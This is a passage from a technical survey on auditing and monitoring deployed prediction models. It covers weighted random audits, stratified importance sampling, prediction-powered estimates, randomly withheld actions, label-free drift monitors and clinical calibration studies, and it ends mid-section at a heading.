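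In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study customer service systems in which a language model scores every case and people review some of them. They prove that if the reviews go to cases that look uncertain or otherwise stand out, the unweighted average of the reviewed cases can remain biased even with infinitely many reviews. Their method weights each review and keeps the rate of routine reviews above zero.

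*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) describes an automatic scorer that flagged chatbot replies for unsupported claims, such as claims about invented films. In an audit that deliberately included many hard cases, 67% of the flags on replies to a neutral prompt were correct. In an audit balanced across models and prompts, the figure was 96%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the second figure rests on only 24 flagged replies and the reference verdicts came from another language model. Searching for hard cases is still a good way to find failures, but an operator should keep the results out of any estimate of how common failures are.

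Every group also needs a minimum audit rate, because no weight can represent a group that nobody audits, and a very low rate is almost as bad. Suppose the operator audits cases in proportion to their scores, again with 100 audits a day. A case with a score of 0.0001 would then have about a 0.01% chance of an audit. If auditors drew it and found a miss, it would count as 9,500 misses. The resulting estimate would be right on average, but a little too low on nearly every day and far too high on a few. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) also warns that small audit rates make corrections unstable. A minimum rate of 0.5% would limit the weight of any case to 200 and use 48 of the 100 daily audits.

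A minimum also ensures that audits continue in groups where the first ones happen to find no events. If a pilot finds no events in 50 audits, Neyman allocation assumes the group has no variation and assigns it no further audits. But 50 audits without an event are compatible with an event rate of up to 6%. Farahat therefore replaces the zero in the formula with 3/n, where n is the number of audits in the pilot.

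The operator must record each case's audit rate at the time of the draw, because rates change with budgets and suspicions and may be impossible to reconstruct later. If two audit programmes can independently pick the same case at rates π₁ and π₂, the rate to record is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂). For rates of 1% and 5%, that is 5.95%. Cases that an expert chose by judgement have no known rate, and *Don't Match the Noise* lists estimating such rates as an open question.

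Customer complaints also produce labels at an unknown rate. If the operator knows which cases led to a complaint, it can still use these labels by counting every miss among those cases and applying the sampling weights only to audits of the rest.

Auditors should not see the model's score. An auditor who knows the model gave a case 0.01 may be quicker to decide that nothing is wrong, which would make the model look better calibrated than it is. Farahat's study found suggestive evidence of a similar effect. A person judged whether 200 job postings were remote, and the relationship between their judgments and pay was about three times as steep when the salary was visible as when it was hidden. The sample was too small to estimate the size of the difference precisely.

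### Stratified importance sampling

Instead of setting one rate per group, an operator can let a model set a different rate for every case. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, combine both ideas in a method called *stratified importance sampling*, which they published in January 2026:

1. Divide the cases into groups, for example by predicted class, and give each group audits in proportion to its size.
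2. Within each group, draw cases at random but favour those that a guide, such as the model's own uncertainty, marks as likely errors.
3. Weight each audited case to undo the favouring, and combine the groups according to their size.

For a group with N_j of the N cases and n_j audits, let q be the probability that a single draw picks a given case, and let Z be 1 if the model's prediction was wrong. The estimate is

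error rate = Σ over groups (N_j / N) × (1 / n_j) × Σ Z / (N_j × q)

The factor N_j × q is how many times more likely a case is to be drawn than under a plain random draw. The estimate is unbiased, even if the scores are not calibrated, as long as every case has a positive chance of selection, the draws within a group are independent and the weighted results have a finite variance.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets with known labels. The table shows each design's efficiency relative to plain random sampling. A value of 4 means random sampling would need roughly four times as many labels for the same precision.

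| Data | Error rate | Labels | Groups only | Guide only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| A proprietary model | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| The same model | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
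| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest gains came where errors were rare and the guide was good at identifying where they were likely. A digit classifier, for example, makes most of its mistakes on badly written digits and tends to give those predictions low confidence. In the breast cancer data, the guide directed sampling to the wrong cases, and on its own it did slightly worse than random sampling. Adding the groups made up for that loss. But groups don't always help. On another set of digits with 80 labels, the guide alone scored 3.44 and the guide with groups only 2.20. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro state that a severe mismatch between the guide and the real errors can eliminate the gain.

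None of these tests included a drift, which is a serious omission for a monitor. Under drift B, the model is confident that the new cases are harmless. Sampling guided by the model's uncertainty would audit those cases less often, and the savings measured in stable conditions would turn into a loss.

### Predictions for every case, corrected by audits

Another family of methods starts with a prediction f of every case's label and uses the audits to measure how far the predictions are off:

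estimated event rate = (1 / n) × Σ [ f + A × (Y − f) / π ]

The sum now covers all n cases. Each contributes its prediction from f, and audited cases also contribute a weighted correction. If f is too low by some amount on average, the corrections add that amount back. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any positive audit rates and any f that does not depend on the label of the case it predicts or on whether that case was audited.

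The model's own score is an obvious choice for f, but when events are rare it barely reduces the standard error, which falls only from 84 to about 83 in the worked example. A score of 0.01 is so close to 0 that the difference between a missed event's outcome and its score is still almost 1.

A second opinion can reduce the standard error much more. Suppose a language model reads all 9,500 cases and flags 76 of the 95 misses, along with 50 harmless cases. Using its verdicts as f and auditing at a uniform rate gives a standard error of 81. The improvement is small because the 50 false flags need correcting too. If the operator instead audits 16 of the 126 flagged cases and 84 of the others, the standard error falls to 49. Prediction and targeting work well together because the flagged cases, where the predictions leave the most doubt, are audited at a higher rate.

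*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives the general rule that each case's audit rate should be proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. The rule is risky because nobody knows that size in advance. The estimate's variance contains the squared error divided by the audit rate, so it can become very large if a case with a large error has a tiny rate. In the paper's survey data, audits guided by a poorly trained model gave noisier estimates than uniform audits. Audits guided by a language model's stated confidence had the same weakness, because the model was often overconfident.

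Li and colleagues address this by blending the guided rates with a uniform rate. They use an initial batch of labels to estimate how good the guide is, then pick the blend with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for error in that estimate. In tests on survey, census and text data, the blend was practically never worse than guided or uniform sampling alone and was sometimes much better. The mathematical guarantee applies to large samples, and they acknowledge that a badly chosen allowance can put the blend too close to one of the two strategies. Even a crude blend helps, because drawing 30% of the 100 daily audits at a uniform rate caps every case's weight in the worked example at about 317.

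*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) chooses 30% of its audits at random when checking datasets for wrong labels. One test deliberately reversed the predictor that guided the audits, either for the first 25 to 100 audits or throughout. The statistical guarantee holds even when the predictor is wrong, but a wrong predictor saves fewer labels, particularly early in the audit.

### Several predictors with different costs

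A hospital may have a cheap screening model and a more expensive specialised one, and neither is best for every patient. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, MITRE, May 2026) extends the method to this situation. For each case, the procedure sets which predictors to consult, their weights and the probability of an audit, all within one budget. The estimate has the same form as before, with a weighted combination of predictions in place of f.

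The procedure needs an initial set of fully labelled cases to learn where each predictor tends to be wrong. Its confidence intervals also require a minimum audit rate above zero and become exact only in large samples.

In three healthcare tasks, the intervals were up to 40% narrower than those of a guided method with a single predictor. They were about 10% narrower for checking whether generated discharge summaries matched the patient's records. For estimating how common an underactive thyroid was, they were up to 40% narrower with the smallest budget and about 20% narrower with the largest. For checking statements about patients' hospital stays, they were about 15% narrower with small budgets and no narrower with large ones. Interval width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a reduction of 10% to 40% corresponds to saving between about a fifth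 and almost two thirds of the labels. The comparison did not include plain random audits.

A wrong guide widens the intervals, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as every case has a known, positive chance of being audited. Brawand and colleagues name drift as a limitation, because the procedure estimates each predictor's errors before deployment and doesn't update those estimates. They also warn that a poor guide can lead to too few audits in some group of patients and so hide a decline there, and they recommend checking the guide separately in each group.

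### Randomised audits of AI agents' work

Ameur and colleagues (November 2026) apply the same kind of estimate to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Developers often use a language model to judge whether an agent succeeded, then correct its verdicts using error rates measured on a separate set of tasks. The correction fails if the judge's error rates vary between tasks. An earlier analysis they cite found that three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of task records but 18% to 48% in the longest third.

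In their design, people audit a random share of each agent's own results. The prediction f is fitted on other cases, and the audit rate for a case is

audit rate = λ × σ, but never below the minimum rate or above 1

where σ is the estimated standard deviation of the case's outcome and λ sets the total budget. The method assumes independent draws at known rates and correct human labels, and it doesn't assume anything about the judge.

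In a simulation with 48 types of task, a uniform random audit of 12% of the agent's results had an error of about 0.02. Corrections based on separately labelled tasks had an average error of 0.188 with 600 labels and 0.077 with 4,800. In another simulation, a 10% audit kept the error below 0.01, while combining three judges without human labels gave an error of 0.034 when the judges made similar mistakes. The audits needed about a tenth of the human labels required for a complete check. The main results are partly synthetic, and the method has not yet been tested on live agents and judges.

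The paper also adapts e-values to audits, so that an operator can look at the results after every case. In 200 simulated streams of 3,000 cases, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every look in only 53.5% of streams. The e-value intervals did so in 99.5% of streams, but they were wider. The method assumes a constant success rate, so a drift monitor would use it to test whether the miss rate is still at its old level. The bets must be smaller than the minimum audit rate, because one audited case can change the running total by as much as 1 divided by that rate, so a very low minimum slows the monitor down.

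### Withholding an action at random

In all these designs, the operator audits cases in which the system took no action. If an action prevents the outcome or stops anyone from recording it, audits can't supply the missing labels, and the operator has to withhold the action from some cases to get them.

Corbin and colleagues simulated randomly withholding some of their alerts, which advise doctors to skip predictable laboratory tests. The modified system withholds each alert with a known probability w. When it withholds an alert, the test goes ahead and counts 1/w times in the evaluation. Tests that would never have triggered an alert count once.

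The researchers used 10,000 orders for each of three blood tests and repeated every simulation 1,000 times. They first withheld 5% of alerts, giving each withheld case a weight of 20, and varied the model's confidence threshold for alerts. Weighting removed the bias in the measured AUROC, which was as high as 20%, at every threshold.

They then varied w from 99% to 1%. As withholding became rarer, the unweighted figure moved further from the truth. The weighted figure remained correct on average, but its variance grew, since each withheld case represents 100 cases when w is 1%. An operator who withholds very few alerts may therefore get an estimate that is too noisy to use.

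Doctors sometimes ignore an alert and order the test anyway, and Corbin and colleagues treat those results as missing. A doctor's reasons may not be recorded, so nobody could calculate the right weight for those results. Results from the random draw can be weighted because the probability of being drawn is known and doesn't depend on the doctor's judgment.

### What audits and withheld actions do to people

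Withholding an alert about a predictable blood test does little harm because the patient just has a test that the doctor wanted to order anyway. Withholding a treatment can do more harm. For example, the hospital that treats 500 patients a day with a score of 0.40 prevents half of their complications. If it withheld treatment from a random 1% of these patients, five a day would go untreated, which would lead to one extra complication a day. After 30 days, the hospital would know the untreated risk with a standard error of 4 percentage points, but there would have been 30 extra complications.

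Auditing an unflagged patient usually benefits the patient, who would otherwise have received no attention, because it may reveal a problem in time to help. Reading 100 extra charts a day requires money and staff time but takes no care away from anyone, whereas withholding the action from flagged patients can. This is a strong reason to audit below the threshold first, and to consider withholding only if the action hides or changes the outcome.

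Audits can cause harm, however. A biopsy carries a risk, and it would be hard to justify performing one on random people with a 1% chance of disease. It is better to wait and see which of them are diagnosed later, even though this adds label delay. Reading private messages or calling customers about ordinary payments is intrusive. Auditing one group at a higher rate concentrates the intrusion on that group, which is another reason to keep rates fairly even.

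If withholding treatment is unavoidable, it does the least harm near the threshold. In the hospital example, where a complication costs ten times as much as treatment, treating a patient with risk p saves 5p − 1 units on average. That is 1 unit at a risk of 0.40, 0.1 units at 0.22 and nothing at the threshold of 0.20. The hospital can therefore randomise treatment for patients just above the threshold with almost no expected loss, as long as the scores are roughly right. If the model underestimates their risk, those patients lose more than expected, so the hospital should start with a small number and decide in advance what result would end the experiment. The hospital would still learn nothing about calibration at high scores, where withholding treatment is hardest to defend.

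Financial losses are easier to put right than harm to health. A bank that randomly lets through some payments it would have blocked can refund the customers who lose money. Lending is more complicated because approving a risky applicant may not help them. Most of the borrowers Monedo approved at random fell behind on their payments.

When an auditor finds a miss, the operator should act on it, for example by refunding the customer or calling the patient in. This doesn't spoil the measurement if the auditor has already recorded the label. But if the event hasn't happened yet, the intervention may prevent it, and the case then belongs with the acted-on cases. If the operator expects this to happen often, auditors can record their own estimate of the risk before anyone intervenes, although this is a weaker label than an observed outcome.

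## Can signals that need no labels fill the gap?

Audits take staff time, and their results may arrive weeks late. But the operator already has the inputs and score for every case. Researchers have proposed many monitors that use only this data, and these could cover all 10,000 daily predictions at almost no cost.

### Accuracy estimated from the model's own scores

If the scores are calibrated, a case left alone with a score of 0.08 has an 8% chance of being a miss. The operator can therefore estimate the day's misses without any labels:

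estimated misses = sum of the scores of all cases not acted on

At the start of the worked example this gives 95 misses a day, which is correct. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to accuracy. They estimate a model's accuracy by averaging its confidences, the stated probabilities that each prediction is correct. They prove that the estimate is right on average if the confidences are calibrated on the current data. They also calculate a range by treating each case as a coin toss with its own probability. For the worked example, the 95% range is about 76 to 114 misses a day.

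This kind of estimate can reveal a problem that a calibration monitor would miss. In the earlier example of patients who lost their test results, every score was still right, but deaths among unflagged patients rose from 16 to 46. The sum of the scores below the threshold rose by the same amount, so the operator could see the change the same day.

Drift B is different. The new cases have scores near 0.01, like the cases they replace, so the estimate stays at 95 while the true number of misses is about 190. With S for the score and Y for the outcome,

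true misses − estimated misses = sum of (Y − S) over all cases not acted on

The right-hand side is the calibration error below the threshold, added up over the day. The estimate is therefore wrong by exactly the amount the monitor was supposed to measure, so using it to check calibration is circular. The range of 76 to 114 is also misleading, because it looks precise but excludes the true value.

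Scores can also become miscalibrated even when the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Kivimäki and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which the outcome depended on the distance from a circle. They recalibrated several models on separate data, then raised the share of hard cases from 20% to 60%. The table compares three of the models before and after this change, on batches of 500 cases.

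| Model | True accuracy | Calibration error | Average error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 92.0% → 87.0% | 0.4 → 0.8 points | 0.9 → 1.0 points |
| Random forest | 90.6% → 84.4% | 1.1 → 4.1 points | 0.9 → 1.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 80.1% → 51.8% | 0.1 → 27.2 points | 1.4 → 26.8 points |

Logistic regression can only separate the two classes with a straight line, so it could not fit the circle. It was very well calibrated on the original mix of cases but very badly calibrated on the new one. Across all the models and degrees of change, the error of the estimate was strongly correlated with the calibration error (0.98 in one scenario and 0.99 in the other).

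Kivimäki and colleagues advise using such estimates only where nobody expects the relation between inputs and outcomes to change, and they point out that there is no reliable way to detect such a change without labels. Two of the four work at NannyML, which develops monitoring software with a similar estimator, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

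A separate model might notice mistakes that the scores don't reflect. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train an *error estimator*, which looks at a case's inputs and predicts how wrong the main model will be. Their estimators were poor at predicting the size of individual errors, but they could often separate cases with large errors from the rest. The method uses only that ability:

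1. Train the estimator on cases with known outcomes.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a cutoff that flags as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.
3. In use, track the share of cases the estimator flags.
4. Raise an alarm when this share exceeds its original level by more than chance and a set tolerance would explain.

The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the share of cases that the estimator wrongly flags does not rise. Amoukou and colleagues found that this condition held for about half the shifts they tested. In the other half, the share rose, but often by less than one percentage point.

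No comparable result bounds the number of harmful drifts that the method fails to detect. Suppose an estimator flags 60% of the misses in the worked example, plus 100 harmless cases a day.

| Change | True misses a day | Cases flagged a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 157 |
| Misses double, and the new ones resemble the old | 190 | 214 |
| Misses double, but the new ones resemble harmless cases | 190 | about 157 |
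| Another 100 harmless cases a day start to resemble old misses | 95 | 217 |

The estimator was trained on past mistakes, so it can go out of date just as the main model can. A harmless change may then add as many flags as a doubling of misses would, as in the last row, and a new fraud scheme may add none.

The experiments are consistent with this. In one, a model that recognised faces did badly on men with blond hair, whom the training data had included, and the estimator soon raised an alarm when their share of the photos increased. Over thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues then trained models to predict income in one US state in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. Only 1.9% of alarms were false there, but the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. An alarm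 therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is little evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

### Separate error estimates for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) estimate the errors of safety classifiers, which read exchanges between users and chatbots and pass or block them. Their estimators use the classifier's internal state, the numbers it computes before it gives a verdict. These numbers can contain information that is not reflected in the verdict.

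A wrong "safe" verdict lets harm through, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Sandoval and Topcu therefore train a separate estimator for each verdict, since a shared one tends to fit the more common verdict at the expense of the other. Suppose that, at some value of a shared estimate, 95% of "safe" verdicts and 75% of "unsafe" verdicts are correct, and 90% of the verdicts are "safe". The best single figure is 93%, which is two points too low for "safe" verdicts and 18 points too high for "unsafe" ones. Separate estimators corrected the classifier's verdicts better than a shared one in all 60 comparisons. Almost all of the gain came from letting each estimator use different features, and calibrating each verdict separately added almost nothing.

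The separate estimate for "safe" verdicts is useful because the number of blocked exchanges doesn't change when a new kind of harmful request gets a "safe" verdict and the system passes it. The alert count also stays the same under drift B. The classifier's score isn't much more useful for detecting missed harm, since the classifier often gives that harm a confident "safe" verdict. On one dataset, estimators that used the internal state of the classifier Llama-Guard-3 caught 70% of the unsafe content it had passed, compared with 22% for estimators that used only its score.

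#### Detection and false alarms

To test detection, Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of the estimators' training and then introduced them one at a time. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary exchanges. Over the next 19,000, the share from the new category rose steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. In the median run, the new category made up 11.5% of traffic when the alarm was raised. By that point, about 420 exchanges from the category would have arrived.

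This is a good result for categories the estimators had never seen, but the campaigns were large, while the new cases in drift B make up 1.9% of traffic. Because the campaigns' share of traffic kept rising in every run, the test doesn't show whether a campaign that stayed at 1.9% would ever trigger an alarm.

The monitor was also allowed a generous 30% chance of a false alarm per 19,000 exchanges. It raised 14 false alarms in 90 clean runs, or 16%. At 10,000 exchanges a day, that rate would produce a false alarm roughly every week and a half. A much simpler monitor, which compares the distribution of the classifier's scores with an earlier one, also detected all 100 campaigns. It was slightly slower, at a median share of 13.4%, but had no false alarms in the same 90 runs. An operator who only wanted detection might well prefer it.

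#### Repairs under a label budget

The error estimators can also override verdicts that are probably wrong. After an alarm, the operator labels some recent traffic and retrains the estimators without changing the classifier. Sandoval and Topcu allowed four attempts with 300 labels each, plus 300 labels to check the result. They accepted a repair if the share of harm caught and the share of harmless content blocked were both within five points of their values before the drift, or better.

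This worked in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels. With every available label, it worked in 87. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the retrained estimators caught more harm than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 successful repairs. A check with 300 labels is also imprecise. In one case, the system failed every check but passed when Sandoval and Topcu evaluated it on 2,820 exchanges.

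A language model applying a written policy produced the labels, and the campaigns were dataset categories rather than real attacks. Sandoval and Topcu also state that they can only assume their estimators are calibrated between rounds of labelling. Access to the internal state therefore makes confidence-based estimates less circular, but some circularity remains.

One test ran five sequences of campaigns and collected labels only after an alarm. After each repair, the monitor used the current traffic, including the most recent campaign, as its new baseline. Two of the sequences ended when a campaign raised no alarm, although the same categories of harm had always triggered one in a fresh system. In one of these two, more than half of the baseline traffic by then came from earlier campaigns. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could find out whether the final campaign in either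 sequence had done any harm.

### Using inputs only to decide when to buy labels

Unlabelled data can also play a smaller part, in which they never raise an alarm themselves but tell the operator when to buy labels. Cao tests this approach. A change in the inputs can be harmless, so the alarm depends only on labels, and the inputs just determine how many cases to label. This can shorten the wait for the next label, which rules based on past labels can't avoid. Cao compares three policies:

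- **Input-triggered labelling** divides the cases into blocks and averages the inputs in each. If a block's average is unusual, the policy labels every case in the next block. The operator sets the cutoff so that normal data trigger labelling in, say, 1% of blocks.
- **Label-history labelling** ignores the inputs. It labels cases while recent results look suspicious and pauses when they don't.
- **The hybrid** gives half the label budget to each of the other two and labels a case when either would.

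The tests used two models trained on Californian census data, one to predict income and one to predict travel time to work. Cao applied them to people elsewhere in the US. The income model had an error rate of 17.1% in California, 27.8% in South Dakota and 14.9% in Washington, DC. Inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC differed from California's by a similar amount, so the size of the input shift did not indicate whether the error rate would rise.

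#### When harmful drift changes the inputs

When the model moved to a state where it did worse, input-triggered labelling with a label rate of 1% took about 840 to 2,030 cases on average to raise an alarm, depending on the task and state. The best of three label-history rules took 3.4 to 4.6 times as long.

The advantage grew as labels became scarcer. When the rate fell from 1% to 0.2%, input-triggered labelling slowed by at most about 17%, because it still labelled nearly everything once the inputs had changed. The label-history rules now took 12 to 19 times as long. The hybrid was practically as fast as input-triggered labelling throughout.

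#### When the inputs stay the same

Cao then made the models wrong more often without changing the inputs. The table shows how many of 500 runs reached 200,000 cases without an alarm.

| Task and label rate | Input-triggered | Label-history | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 153 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, 0.5% | 316 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, 0.2% | 458 | 0 | 4 |
| Travel time, 1% | 411 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel time, 0.5% | 493 | 0 | 0 |
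| Travel time, 0.2% | 500 | 2 | 49 |

When the inputs don't change, the input-triggered policy labels cases only when a block looks unusual by chance, so evidence builds slowly. In the last row, the policy would need about 1.3 million cases to gather enough evidence, more than six times the length of the test. The hybrid detected most of these drifts but took about twice as long as label-history labelling because it had only half the budget for them.

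#### When the change is harmless

The income model became more accurate when it moved to Washington, DC, but the inputs there constantly looked unusual, so input-triggered labelling covered more than 99.7% of cases. In Alaska, input-triggered labelling and the hybrid each covered about 99.98%. The 1% budget did not prevent this, because it applied only to data like California's.

For the operator in the worked example, this would mean almost 10,000 labels a day instead of about 100. A daily cap would limit the labelling, but it would also slow the response to real drift. The operator could also accept the new inputs as normal once enough labels have shown that the model still works. Cao tried a version of this on the income task, and it reduced the labelling in Washington.

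#### Would drift B trigger labelling?

Drift B changes about 2% of the cases below the threshold. If the new payments are three standard deviations larger than ordinary ones, the average payment rises by 0.06 standard deviations. An average over 2,500 payments, or about six hours of traffic, has a standard error of 0.02 standard deviations, which is small enough to detect the change. If the new payments were only one standard deviation larger, detection would take 22,500 cases, or more than two days. That is still much faster than auditing 100 random cases a day, which would take 35 days.

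In practice, the average payment probably varies by more than this between a Tuesday and a Saturday, so a trigger sensitive enough to detect drift B might go off every weekend. And if the fraudsters copy ordinary payments, the inputs contain nothing to detect.

### Combining triggers with random labels

Two other systems use unlabelled data to decide how much to label, but both keep labelling when the data look normal. One, the MLDemon monitor described earlier, keeps a minimum label rate because a rule that labels only after unusual inputs can fail completely. Ginart and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from such a rule doesn't shrink even when drift is very slow, whereas MLDemon and a fixed schedule both do better as drift slows.

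The tests covered eight data streams with three measures of error each, which gave 24 comparisons. MLDemon had the best balance of labels and errors in 19 of them and was never more than 18% worse than the best method. The rule that relied only on unusual inputs was 62% worse than the best on average, though it was the best in a few comparisons where the inputs happened to be a good guide.

The other system, Drift2Act, which Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) present in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, also decides what to do after a warning. It uses changes in the inputs and in the model's uncertainty to choose how many recent cases to label, then picks those cases at random. From their labels it calculates an upper bound on the current error rate:

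upper bound = error rate in the sample + a margin that shrinks as the sample grows

If the bound is below a set limit, the system keeps running and makes at most small corrections. Otherwise, it passes cases to people and schedules retraining or a return to an older model. A shortage of labels widens the margin, which makes the bound more likely to exceed the limit. With the monitors discussed earlier in this section, however, a lack of evidence produces the same result as evidence that the model is working well.

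Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on three image streams with delayed labels and an error limit of 20%. It broke that limit 0, 1 and 0 times, compared with 7, 11 and 8 times for the same system without the bound, but its operating costs were 26% to 32% higher. Drift2Act didn't detect drift any sooner, so the benefit came from what it did after detection.

A small sample is enough to check a limit of 20%, but rare events need many more labels. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the cases left alone are misses takes about 600 random labels if the true rate is 1%, or six days of work at 100 audits a day.

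### Which drifts still need a random audit

The value of an unlabelled signal depends on how the drift affects the data that the operator already has.

| Change | What the operator can see without labels |
|---|---|
| More cases score just below the threshold, and their scores are right | The sum of the low scores rises |
| The model loses an input, such as a blood test | More inputs are missing |
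| Cases the model is known to handle badly become more common | An error estimator flags more cases |
| A new kind of case has unusual inputs | The inputs change, but whether this is harmful remains unknown |
| A new kind of case looks like ordinary ones | Nothing |
| Events become more common in a group whose inputs stay the same | Nothing |

A random audit can detect the changes in the last two rows because a case's chance of being audited doesn't depend on how suspicious it looks. It also provides the labels needed to check whether an error estimator still works. No amount of unlabelled data can replace the audit for either purpose.

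In Cao's results, cutting the label rate from 1% to 0.2% hardly slowed input-triggered labelling, but it almost quadrupled the time that label-history labelling took to detect drifts with unchanged inputs. This suggests that labels that don't depend on the inputs should get most of the budget. Cao tested only equal shares, so the best split is unknown, but the worked example supports the same conclusion. If the operator reserves 10 of 100 daily audits for unusual inputs and draws the other 90 at random, the random audits alone detect drift B after 39 days, compared with 35 days if all 100 are random and 71 days if only 50 are.

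## How far does monitoring in practice cover the unchecked predictions?

Several long-term studies of clinical models include outcomes for patients on both sides of the threshold because hospitals record deaths, readmissions and transfers to intensive care for everyone, not because anyone audited the patients the model didn't flag. Where no such record exists, as in most fraud review, an operator has to pay for the missing labels, and none of the official texts discussed below explicitly requires this.

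### Models that predict outcomes recorded for everyone

Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, built a calculator that estimates whether a patient admitted with COVID-19 will be alive after 28 days. They used the records of 34,912 patients admitted to Northwell Health hospitals from March 2020 to early April 2022. Of the 25,677 patients in the later test group, 89.1% survived, compared with 77.0% of the earlier patients. The original model still ranked patients almost as well as before (AUROC 0.758, down from 0.772), but its average calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.119. This measure resembles ECE but takes event rates from a smooth curve instead of bins.

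The team then tested a procedure that corrects the model automatically:

1. Calculate the calibration error over a window of 2,000 patients.
2. If the error is above 0.03, recalibrate the model.
3. Move the window forward by 500 patients and repeat.

With these corrections, the error over the whole test group was 0.016, and the AUROC was practically unchanged at 0.755. At the study's average rate of admissions, 500 patients arrived in about 11 days and 2,000 in about six weeks. In live use, the hospital would also have to wait for the last patients in each window to reach day 28.

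Every patient in the analysis had a known outcome, whatever their score. The researchers had excluded 3,166 of the original 38,078 patients, some because they were transferred to hospitals outside the group and nobody knew whether they had survived.

This kind of drift is fairly easy to detect. Moving all the scores in the same direction was enough to reduce the error to 0.021, so most of the problem was a general underestimate of survival. A monitor restricted to the patients at highest risk would probably have detected it too. Drift B, which adds only about 0.01 to the average error, would stay below the limit of 0.03 even if the operator had every label.

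Davis and colleagues also ran an automatic monitor on their surgical models, covering 2014 to 2023. The monitor updates a calibration curve as outcomes arrive. The drift detector ADWIN tracks the gap between the scores and this curve and raises an alarm only when the gap grows. A test on the most recent cases then determines whether to leave the model alone or apply one of three increasingly flexible corrections. Over the ten years, the procedure recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Two of the readmission updates came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery.

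The outcomes came from a national database that covers every eligible operation, so this monitor also had labels for patients below the threshold. In the first test, 18% of deaths, 28% of pneumonia cases and 31% of readmissions were among patients the models would not have flagged. The researchers had built the models themselves, and the study was retrospective, so the results don't show how the monitor would perform once surgeons act on the scores.

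The cancer centre's mortality model and the Veterans Health Administration's risk algorithm have the same advantage, because deaths and hospital admissions enter the records whether or not a model flagged the patient. Researchers can study misses over many years only where somebody has recorded them, so the published evidence probably makes monitoring look more complete than it is in the average deployed system.

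### Four clinical systems after deployment

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds. The table gives the calibration slope and the AUROC before deployment, in the first six months after it, and later. The slope corresponds to γ in the formula for the CUSUM chart. It is 1 for a calibrated model, and a lower value means the scores are too extreme.

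| System and outcome | Usual label delay | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 |
| B: sepsis, as diagnosed by doctors | 3–14 days | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 |
| C: confirmed diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 |
| D: adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7–30 days | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 |

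Kopanitsa concludes that calibration drift is an early sign of failure. Systems A and B support this well, because their calibration slopes fell by 0.13 within six months while their AUROC hardly moved. The evidence from the other two systems is weaker, because their early changes in slope were small enough for the confidence intervals to overlap, and system D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same months. The number of predictions also overstates the amount of evidence. System A made 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients, or roughly 12 each, and predictions for the same patient are not independent.

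The later figures for system A show how checking only high scores could mislead. Its intercept, which corresponds to the logarithm of δ, had fallen to −0.36. If the slope and intercept describe a single curve, patients with a score of 0.60 had a true event rate of about 48%, while those with a score of 0.02 had a rate of about 4%. Scores above roughly 0.22 were too high, and those below it were too low. An operator who checked only the high scores would conclude that the model overestimates risk, but lowering all the scores would make the low ones even less accurate. Some analysts estimate the intercept separately from the slope, which would put the score at which the error changes direction lower than 0.22. Under both methods, the curve summarises all the predictions together and can't replace labels from each score range.

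#### Labels below the threshold

The study took its labels from routine clinical records, so in principle it covered patients without an alert, but how well it covered them depends on the outcome. Staff record every transfer to intensive care, whereas sepsis is diagnosed only if somebody suspects it. If an alert makes doctors look for sepsis, they will find more of it among flagged patients. If nobody recognises sepsis in a patient without an alert, the study counts the patient as a non-event and the low score looks correct. Kopanitsa doesn't report whether the labels were equally complete for patients with and without alerts. The analysis also leaves out the effect of alerts on treatment, although the paper acknowledges that earlier treatment can change the outcome.

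#### Warnings from missing and late data

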